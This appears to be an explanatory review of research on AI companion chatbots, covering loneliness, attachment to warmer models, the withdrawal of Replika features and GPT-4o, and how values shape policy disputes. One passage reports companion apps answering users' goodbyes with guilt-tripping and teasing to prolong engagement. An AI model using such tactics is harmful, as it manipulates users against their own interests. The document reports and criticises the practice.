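Even when a chatbot does better than the alternative, the difference can be small. In one experiment, 1,034 Americans and Canadians either talked to a chatbot about their past month or wrote about it in a journal. Those who talked to the chatbot felt more socially connected afterwards than those who kept a journal. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

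How close people feel to an AI also depends partly on whether they think it is human. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online experiments in which participants exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner for 15 minutes. In deep conversations, participants who thought they were talking to a person felt closer to their partner when an AI had written the answers than when a human had. Participants who were told their partner was an AI felt less close to it, but still felt some closeness. Across nine other studies with 6,282 people, participants rated the same or similar words as more empathic when they believed a human had written them. These findings give some support to Sparrow's worry about delusion, since people feel closest to an AI when they mistake it for a human, though they can also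 feel close to one they know is an AI.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which the chatbot wrote about 57 words per turn and the human listeners about 15, so any preference for the chatbot may partly reflect the length of its replies. If AI support works better for people who choose it, as those experiments found, the longer trials that assign chatbots at random may underestimate how much committed users benefit.

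### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (on whatever they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). They measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

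The groups barely differed. The two voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text, by 0.03 and 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent, which does not fit the assumption that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

Even the small advantage for voice is doubtful. The researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but the voices seem to have led people to use it longer. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 minutes typing. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, so holding time constant could hide part of the voices' effect.

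In a month-long trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so even after adjusting for loneliness at the start, they could not rule out that a bad month made some people both lonelier and inclined to talk to ChatGPT for longer. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using one.

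Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the effects of how hard a model tries to bond with its user, the central design choice in the companionship dispute. They call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding the pattern while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. This let the researchers set the warmth to different levels, which users could not easily change through conversation.

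In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to a model set to one of five levels of warmth for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters and others British politics, and only some had a model that remembered them. Participants rated the warmer models more engaging by an average of 7 points out of 100, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

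Attachment, however, was higher among people who used warmer models. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points, and this difference grew over the month even as the sense of being understood declined. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

None of this affected participants' wellbeing much. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used warmer models and people who used colder ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A month with a warm model rather than a cold one is therefore unlikely to make the average person noticeably happier or unhappier. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.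 A comparison with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the politics group improved while the personal group stayed the same.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants showed a pattern they associate with dependence, in which a person wants something more while liking it less. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, one more showed the pattern than among 11 who discussed politics with a cold model. The study measured "wanting" as sadness at the end of conversations, which rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. That sadness may reflect only ordinary fondness, and the pattern came with no measured loss of wellbeing, so the figure does not mean that one in 11 people became addicted. People's scores can also differ from how they describe themselves. *Longitudinal Study on Social and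 Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that 21 of the 45 participants who reported increased attachment denied having developed an emotional attachment to the AI.

The most useful result for developers may be that attachment peaked when the model was moderately warm, while the warmest model put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from neutral to that peak. A company that forbids only the most extravagant declarations of love would therefore still allow the behaviour that creates the most attachment.

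Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Participants also saw the tactics as manipulative and became more inclined to stop using the app. The experiments measured a few extra minutes of use, not long-term harm, but it is hard to think of a benefit to users that would justify the practice.

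A chatbot designed for the user's welfare can do a little good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellness app for university students, against a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and slightly faster among students with the app. The standardised effect was 0.03, too small for most students to notice. Flourish is also very different from an artificial girlfriend, so the trial is weak evidence about companion apps in general.

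### Giving it up, and using it for a year

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, paid them to avoid AI assistants, and randomly assigned them to do so for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services.

Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more social support and saw other people in person more often. A difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. Mood and broader wellbeing did not detectably change. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe.

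The trial has weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Participants knew which group they were in and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. In the one-day group, 26 percent did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded the people most attached to it.

Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3 percent of their conversations, and 84 percent said productivity was their most frequent use. If the result holds up, an ordinary assistant can displace human contact by being useful. Banning artificial romance would not prevent this, and critics who worry about displacement would also have to worry about everyday uses such as asking for recipes.

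Of the teams led by Zhao and De Freitas, one found that talking to AI reduces loneliness and the other found that giving it up does. These findings can both be true, because a conversation with a chatbot may help on a lonely evening and also replace a phone call that would have helped more. To find out how the two effects balance, a trial would need to follow users of AI companions for months and include a group that stops using them.

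The closest study so far is observational. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended later to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, an association explained mainly by less time spent with other people in person.

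These associations were weak, with standardised values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for each indirect path. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. For example, someone whose friends moved away during the year would have had less company, felt worse and perhaps used the chatbot more often. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

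Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationships with AI had been good for them, and some relied on a companion between therapy sessions. One participant felt helped but wondered whether the chatbot had given "just the answer I wanted to hear". In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), most people who had never used a companion chatbot thought that becoming dependent on one would be very bad, while users took a more favourable view. Experience may have changed the users' minds, or people who dislike the idea of a companion chatbot may never try one.

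### When companies take companions away

Companies occasionally take an AI companion away from people who are attached to it, which few ethics boards would allow a researcher to do. Such a removal can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes some people's situation and lets researchers compare them with others.

After Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users complained that their companion's whole personality had gone. The company's chief executive later agreed, writing "gone was your unique relationship", as Fabes recounts. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) and found that users who felt their companion no longer had the same identity were more likely to mourn it and valued the new version less than the old one. In related surveys, users said they felt closer to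 their companion than to their best human friend.

In March 2023 Replika restored erotic conversations, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. Researchers with access to the company's data could have compared people who joined just before that date with people who joined just after it. The two groups would have been much alike, except that only the first could have erotic conversations. Reddit posts cannot replace that comparison, because people who didn't mind the removal had little reason to write.

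OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, it brought the model back for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which at ChatGPT's size could mean several hundred thousand people. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the "#Keep4o" campaign. Some people had lost a companion and others a tool they had built their work around, and both groups were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice.

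Both episodes show that some people form real attachments to software and suffer when a company abruptly changes it. Their grief does not show whether the companion had been good or bad for them, because people can miss things that helped them, such as a dog, as well as things that harmed them, such as cigarettes. To find out, researchers would need to know how users were doing before they started using the companion, while they had it, and some months after they lost it.

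The distress counts as a harm of removal, whatever one thinks of the relationship. Its size probably depends on how the company removes the companion. Zhao and colleagues found no drop in mood among people who gave up AI for two weeks, but those people had agreed to stop, were paid for it and knew when the break would end. In the British trial, 16 percent of participants felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest model, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other settings. A company that makes a companion curt before retiring it may therefore make the loss harder.

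### Erotic chat and research on pornography

None of these trials tested erotic conversation with a chatbot, so they provide no evidence on whether it makes adults happier, lonelier or less patient with a human partner. The MIT trial used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse erotica, and the British trial assigned conversations about personal matters or politics. Researchers could test the effects of erotic chat by paying adults who already use erotic chatbots to stop for a month, much as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

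People on both sides also cite research on pornography, which is much older but also disputed. Wright, Tokunaga and colleagues combined 50 studies in *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (2017) and found that men who used pornography were less satisfied with their sex lives and relationships. Most such studies cannot show whether the pornography use caused the dissatisfaction or resulted from it. Researchers also disagree about whether pornography is linked to aggression, which matters for Richardson's claim that compliant partners teach bad habits. A 2016 review by Wright and colleagues linked pornography use to sexual aggression, but Ferguson and Hartley later reviewed the evidence and found it too weak and inconsistent to support that conclusion.

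The most heated dispute is over whether compulsive pornography use is an addiction. The World Health Organization recognises compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which can include uncontrolled use of pornography, but classifies it as an impulse control disorder, not an addiction. Its definition excludes people whose distress comes entirely from moral disapproval of their own behaviour.

That exclusion reflects a large body of research. A review by Joshua Grubbs and colleagues, *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* (2019), found that people who think pornography is wrong are more likely to believe they are addicted to it, even when they use little. Their distress is real, and a religious user might have good reason to stop, but this distress is not evidence that pornography damages people who do not think it is wrong. The same caution applies to the French poll in which more than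 half of companion users reported feeling addicted. Nobody can tell how many had lost control without knowing how much they used the apps, whether they had tried to stop and what they thought of the habit.

Fernandez and colleagues (2023) tested one part of the addiction account, withdrawal, by asking regular pornography users to abstain for seven days and comparing them with others who carried on as usual. Overall, those who abstained did not show clear withdrawal symptoms. A week is short and most participants were not heavy users, so the result does not rule out serious problems in a minority. A similar trial with users of erotic chatbots would be cheap to run.

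Researchers can learn about measurement from these pornography studies, especially the risk of taking self-diagnosed addiction at face value, but can't use them to estimate the effects of chatbots. Unlike a video, a chatbot responds to one person, may remember what that person liked and can suggest the next scene, which might make it more absorbing than pornography. But text involves no performers, and a user who writes half the story may have more control over where it goes. An erotic chatbot may also ask about the user's day, and pornography research provides little evidence about combining erotic content with companionship.

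### How well supported each effect is

The ratings below concern adults and cover only whether an effect exists, which does not by itself settle what a company should allow.

| Effect | Support | Main evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a short time | Well supported | Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues; no comparable evidence of lasting relief |
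| Warmer models make people more attached | Well supported | Kirk and colleagues' trial; four weeks, with assigned users |
| Guilt and teasing at goodbye keep people talking | Well supported | Audit and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues; brief chats only |
| Abrupt removal distresses some attached users | Well supported | Replika and GPT-4o; how many users and for how long is unknown |
| A warm model changes average wellbeing over a month, compared with a cold one | Evidence against all but a very small effect | Kirk and colleagues' trial; vulnerable users may differ |
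| Using AI assistants increases loneliness | Weakly supported | Zhao and colleagues' trial; a small effect, mostly among people using AI for practical tasks |
| Heavy use causes loneliness and dependence | Weakly supported | Fang and colleagues; people chose how long to talk |
| Years of companionship lower wellbeing by displacing human contact | Weakly supported | Zhang and colleagues; one year, observational, high dropout |
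| AI romance weakens the skills needed with human partners | Unmeasured in these studies | Predictions by therapists and other critics |
| Erotic chat helps or harms adults | Unmeasured in these studies | Disputed comparisons with pornography |
| Compliant chatbots change how users treat people | Unmeasured in these studies | Disputed research on pornography and aggression |

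## Why the same evidence supports different policies

Better studies would fill many of these gaps, but people could accept every result and still disagree about what a company should allow. An example with made-up numbers shows how.

### An invented example

A company is deciding whether to offer adults a romantic chatbot. Out of every 1,000 users, 900 would get mild enjoyment from it, worth +1 each, 50 would get a great deal of help, worth +10 each, and x would become dependent on it, worth −20 each. The groups can overlap, since a user may enjoy the chatbot and also become dependent on it.

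Anna counts all three effects. The enjoyment comes to 900 points and the help to 500, so she permits the chatbot if 20x is less than 1,400, which means x is below 70. Ben gives the enjoyment no weight, because he doesn't think mild amusement for some people can make up for dependence in others. He compares only the 500 points of help with 20x, so he permits the chatbot if x is below 25.

If a study finds that x is 10, Anna and Ben both permit the chatbot, and if x is 100, they both refuse it. If x is 45, Anna permits it and Ben refuses, and a larger study confirming that figure would only make each of them more confident. Evidence settles their dispute only if it shows that x is below 25 or above 70.

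Two other people would hold the same position whatever the value of x. Carol thinks adults have a right to choose their own companions, and Dennis thinks simulated intimacy is wrong in itself.

| Dependent users per 1,000 | Anna | Ben | Carol | Dennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| 45 | Permit | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |
| 100 | Refuse | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |

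The points are open to dispute. No study could establish that dependence is worth −20, because that number is a judgment of how bad dependence is compared with a pleasant evening. If Ben thought it twice as bad, his limit would fall to 12.5. Researchers could ask formerly dependent users how much enjoyment they would have given up to avoid dependence, but someone would still have to decide whether those users' answers should count for more than anyone else's. Real companies don't assign points like this, but a company that knows roughly how many users become dependent and keeps selling the product has implicitly accepted some trade-off between dependence and enjoyment.

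### How much proof is enough

Anna and Ben knew x, but real developers have to decide while x is uncertain. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that deciding under uncertainty requires value judgments even in science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

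Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes two errors that researchers have to balance. A false positive means finding an effect that isn't there, and a false negative means missing one that is. With a given test, researchers can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. To reduce both, they need a better test, such as a larger study. A false positive about harm from companion chatbots could deprive adults of something harmless, while a false negative could leave them using something that hurts them.

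A simple rule shows how the costs of these errors determine the amount of proof needed. Let p be the probability that the chatbot is harmful on balance. B is the net benefit of permitting it if it turns out to be harmless, and C is the net loss if it turns out to be harmful. If refusing counts as zero, the expected value of permitting is

(1 − p) × B − p × C.

This is positive when p is below B/(B + C), so the company should permit if p is below that threshold. If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the company should permit whenever harm is less likely than not. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, it should permit only when the probability of harm is below 10 percent.

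Suppose studies have narrowed x to either 20 or 120, with a 20 percent chance of 120. For Anna, permitting gains 1,000 points if x is 20 (1,400 minus 400) and loses 1,000 if it is 120 (2,400 minus 1,400). She would accept up to a 50 percent chance of 120 (1,000/2,000), so she permits. Ben, who ignores the enjoyment, would gain only 100 points or lose 1,900. His limit is 5 percent (100/2,000), so he refuses. Anna will say the evidence of safety is good enough, and Ben will say it isn't. They may accuse each other of ignoring the science, although neither has misread a study.

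The rule is only a starting point, because refusing also has drawbacks when it means taking away a companion that people already have, and a company can often wait for more evidence or offer a restricted version.

One objection to Rudner is that scientists should only report the probability of harm and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that his argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

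Douglas's more practical answer is that researchers make judgment calls long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and reached different tumour counts each time. For the third count, in 1990, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request, and they settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Calling every borderline growth cancerous protects the public at the industry's expense, and calling them all harmless does the reverse. People who label conversations with chatbots have to make similar judgments.

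### What counts as dependence

Researchers have to define dependence before they can count cases of it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely roleplay. At least three people coded each conversation, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority accepted. They found behaviour related to "emotional overreliance" in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but observable harm linked to the AI in only 10.5 percent. They labelled the harm as dependency in six conversations, or 5.3 percent.

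Those figures would make x about 632, 105 or 53 per 1,000. Anna and Ben would both refuse at 632 or 105 but would disagree at 53. None of these numbers is an estimate of the real x, because the donated conversations are not a random sample of users. But the choice of definition alone changes the count about twelvefold.

The wider definition gives such a high figure because it includes some ordinary behaviour. Users most often shared details of their private lives. The behaviour that appeared in the most conversations, 58 of the 72 with any sign of overreliance, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". Someone who is comfortable with AI companionship would call this using the product as intended. Nguyen and colleagues caution that no single behaviour establishes harm. Clearer signs of trouble were rare. Users dismissed the need to talk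 to other people five times, and the coders found one instance of compulsive return.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why overreliance on a machine is harder to identify in emotional support than in factual advice. People rely too much on factual advice when they accept a wrong answer, but emotional support has no wrong answer to check against. A limit based on intensity would therefore require someone to decide how much support is too much. The researchers look instead for reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. These criteria are better than hours of use, but they still require judgments, such as whether exclusivity is a problem when many couples promise it to each other.

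*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that eight gave no explicit definition of it. Researchers had adapted questions from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones and fast food. Most of the resulting questionnaires are based on the assumption that heavy AI use works like an addiction, so they can't test whether it does. One counted both "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" toward dependence, so affection for ChatGPT would raise a user's score.

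Satchell, Fido and colleagues, in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, satirised social media addiction scales by rewording them to ask about time spent with friends. A common scoring rule, which counts even "neither agree nor disagree" as a symptom, classed 69 percent of 807 people as addicted to their friends. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers should not call heavy chatbot use an addiction without convincing evidence of distress, impaired control and damage to everyday functioning.

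A scale can also miss people who have a problem. To measure dependence in the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues used statements such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, nearly the same statement did not significantly distinguish participants classed as dependent on AI from the rest. The median answer in both groups was the lowest possible. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference, but people can also rely on AI in ways they wouldn't describe so dramatically.

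Researchers may agree about what people felt but classify it differently, and each classification supports a different side in the argument over Replika. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief and anger of Replika users who lost erotic roleplay as similar to withdrawal from an addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which concerns mental health apps, also allows for withdrawal, but suggests that distress at suddenly losing a support service may be an expected response and a consumer protection issue.

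Even a careful definition of harm can favour one side. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares a world with a companion to a world without it and to a world with a more responsibly designed one. The paper focuses on substantial harm to people and does not weigh it against benefits to others. That is reasonable in a study meant to identify dangers, but Anna would also need to weigh those benefits before basing her policy on the result.

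Words such as "healthy" and "exploitation" raise the same difficulty, since nobody can count exploited users without a view of what a fair bargain would be. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish cases where a system has yet to learn something about its environment from cases where people have no agreed standard for it to follow, and argue that mathematics alone cannot supply that standard. Researchers can at least avoid hiding the value judgment by reporting concrete outcomes, such as lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and hours spent with friends, and letting readers with different values decide how much each one matters.

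### Small groups hidden by averages

Suppose x is 60. Anna's total is then +200, or +0.2 per user. A researcher who reported only the average would call the chatbot mildly beneficial, even though 60 people would have been badly hurt. Likewise, the British trial of warmer and colder models found an average effect of almost zero, but a few people may have done much worse and others much better.

Harm may well be concentrated among a few users. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 72 of the conversations they studied. Five of these contained 60.7 percent of the user messages that showed it, while the median conversation had four such messages. This partly reflects length, since a user who writes thousands of messages has more chances to show overreliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the risks of AI companions probably also vary by user group, use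 and design.

Rare harm is also hard to detect. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody it would harm. At the same rate, an app with ten million users would seriously harm 10,000. Douglas describes a similar problem with the dioxin study, which had only 50 female rats at each dose and so could not detect a one percent rise in cancer. Some scientists saw no effect at the lowest dose and took this as a sign that the dose was safe, while others thought the study was too small to show an effect.

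If researchers did find the harmed group, people would still disagree about how much weight to give its losses. Anna counts everyone's gains and losses equally. Someone who thinks the worst-off deserve priority might count each dependent user's loss double. Even if they valued the mild enjoyment as Anna does, they would then permit the chatbot only if x were below 35.

A developer can avoid part of this choice by protecting the people at risk without refusing everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stepping in gradually when worrying behaviours recur and combine. That would require software to monitor intimate conversations. The language models the researchers tested detected 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well, but missed every instance of two of the most worrying, compulsive return and users dismissing the need to talk to others. The researchers had only six examples of these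 two behaviours in total.

### Learning from use

Nobody can measure the effects of a ten-year relationship with an artificial partner until some people have had one. David Collingridge described this general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

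People depend on companion chatbots emotionally as well as economically. The users who could provide the best long-term evidence are also the ones a company would hurt most by withdrawing the product. Ben can object that a company should not run such an experiment on its customers. Anna can reply that refusing has drawbacks too, and that a company that never offers the product won't learn whether it was right to refuse.

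*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that isolated people may be more likely to seek intensive companionship in the first place, so watching existing users is not enough. A company could get far better evidence by offering a companion to a randomly chosen half of adult volunteers and putting the others on a waiting list for a year. That evidence would cover only one year, and Dennis would object to the trial as much as to the product.

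A cautious company can also learn from a bolder competitor, as OpenAI might from Meta. But people who choose Meta's product may differ from those who would use OpenAI's, and a company that thinks it is wrong to impose the risk would be relying on another company to do so.

Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct later. This favours starting with a tool that writes erotic stories and keeps no memory between sessions, because a company can withdraw it without ending anyone's relationship. A companion that shares years of history with a user is much harder to withdraw. But people who object to erotic content in itself would still oppose starting with the story tool.

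### Which finding would change your policy?

This argument may exaggerate the role of values. Anna and Ben agree on the facts only because the example stipulates them, and real opponents seldom have that much in common. Someone who calls artificial partners degrading may also expect them to leave most users lonelier, while someone who defends adult freedom may expect them to hurt very few people. If one thinks x is 200 and the other thinks it is 10, they may be arguing about facts in moral language, and a good study could settle the dispute.

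This matters because nobody has yet measured several of the most disputed effects. Asking each side which finding would change its policy can help distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about values. The question works best when it concerns a specific policy and is asked before the results are in. A critic might say that she would accept romantic chatbots if a year-long trial found that users saw their friends as often as before. Her disagreement with anyone who expects that result is then mostly factual. Anna and Ben would answer 70 and 25, so research could settle their dispute if the result fell outside that range, but not if it fell within it.

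Someone who opposes erotic chat because of the danger to minors might change their mind if the error rate in age checks were low enough. But if they would accept only a rate of zero, better checks won't settle the dispute, because no method can achieve that.

Carol and Dennis would say that no value of x could change their minds, but other facts might. Carol might give up her belief in free choice if evidence showed that users try to leave and can't. If Dennis objects to deception, he might soften on learning that users treat the romance as fiction, but he won't if he objects to simulated intimacy itself.

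People can be wrong about what would change their minds, and some will demand stronger evidence after an unwelcome result. This is easier to notice if they wrote down their answers beforehand. Others may refuse to name any finding because they distrust research funded by AI companies. It is useful to ask them what they would think if they trusted the study.

Before it commissions research, a developer can also ask its own executives whether any finding would change their decision. If they would refuse erotic content whatever the research found, perhaps because they don't want the company to be known for it, they should not tell the public that they are refusing for lack of evidence. Similarly, a company that promises to study the effects of its companion but would keep selling it whatever the studies found should not tell the public that its decision depends on them.

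## Why argument rarely brings the sides together

Someone who has said what finding would change her mind still has to judge fairly whether a new study contains it. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, though on older controversies such as the death penalty, gun control and sexual taboos, not chatbots.

### How people read evidence they dislike

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment with 48 Stanford students, half of them firmly in favour of capital punishment and half firmly against it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not, along with criticisms of each. The students rated how well each study had been conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that supported their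 view and −1.6 to the other, while opponents gave −0.3 to the study that supported theirs and −2.1 to the other. Reading the same mixed evidence seemed to push the two sides further apart, as supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for refutations, and so judged those arguments weaker. This extra scrutiny helps explain why argument rarely brings the sides together, but it can be reasonable. A reader who knows of ten good studies should be suspicious of an eleventh that contradicts them. But if she has never looked for flaws in the first ten, she can't tell whether they are any better than the eleventh.

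The Stanford result is weaker than its fame suggests. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that the experiment had no control group, because every student saw the same mixed evidence, and that the students reported their own change of mind. When Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online, they got much the same answers. But those people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned participants to different combinations of studies, such as two in favour of deterrence, two against, or one of each. Comparing these groups showed that people moved towards the evidence. According to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects some of the figures, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour would make supporters more favourable by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale and opponents by 0.23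 points, though the smaller shift may be due to chance.

The experiment also measured belief in deterrence separately from support for the death penalty, and belief in deterrence moved more. Among people who began with moderate views, each study in favour raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points but raised support for the death penalty by only 0.06, an increase indistinguishable from zero. This difference is consistent with many people favouring or opposing executions for reasons unrelated to crime rates. Dennis, from the earlier example, could likewise accept that companion chatbots relieve loneliness and still oppose them.

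Other research suggests that evidence seldom backfires. Guess and Coppock found no backlash in two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. Drawing on 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that persuasion fit the description in his title, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate people more extreme. For *Confronting core issues*, researchers had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against the position each participant cared about most. People hardened their views only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Companion users who are mocked online may therefore become more attached to their position, while a civil critic could at least shift their view of the facts a little.

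### Does it help to be good with numbers?

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among people who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. A larger share of the cream's users got worse (25 percent, compared with 16 percent of the others), but the cream looks effective to a reader who notices only that 223 is the largest number.

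Participants who were good with numbers solved the skin cream problem more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In that version, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan argued that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when their first impression is unwelcome.

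Attempts to replicate Kahan's study have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. A company therefore has little reason to fear that its best statisticians will be the most biased readers of its research. They may still be biased, since both less and more numerate people in Kahan's study did worse when the right answer was unwelcome.

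### Private acts that people condemn

Liberal defenders of erotic chat usually ask who it harms. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested how much different people's moral judgments depend on harm. They interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre, half from richer groups and half from poorer ones. They told them stories about acts that were offensive but did no obvious harm. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, told only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

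Interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong even in a country where it was customary. In the story about the chicken, 23 percent of the Philadelphia students thought the act would be wrong anywhere, compared with 87 percent of poorer adults in each of the three cities. The groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw. Even in answers from people who found a story both harmless and offensive, the students called the act universally wrong in 10 percent of cases and poorer Philadelphians in 60 percent.

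Haidt later stressed that the differences between social classes were much larger than those between Brazil and the United States. Class may not be the cause, though, because the richer Philadelphians were white university students, while the poorer ones were black, mostly Baptist, and recruited outside a McDonald's. The interviews are also more than thirty years old. But if most staff at AI companies resemble the students, they may overestimate how many of their users think an act is acceptable as long as it hurts nobody.

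### When people run out of reasons

Haidt and two other colleagues later asked 31 students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. In the story, they both consent, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 percent of the students thought this was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged every objection, and the figure rose only to 32 percent. Many students could not say why they still disapproved. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, refuting a critic's arguments against AI romance does little to change the intuition behind her disapproval.

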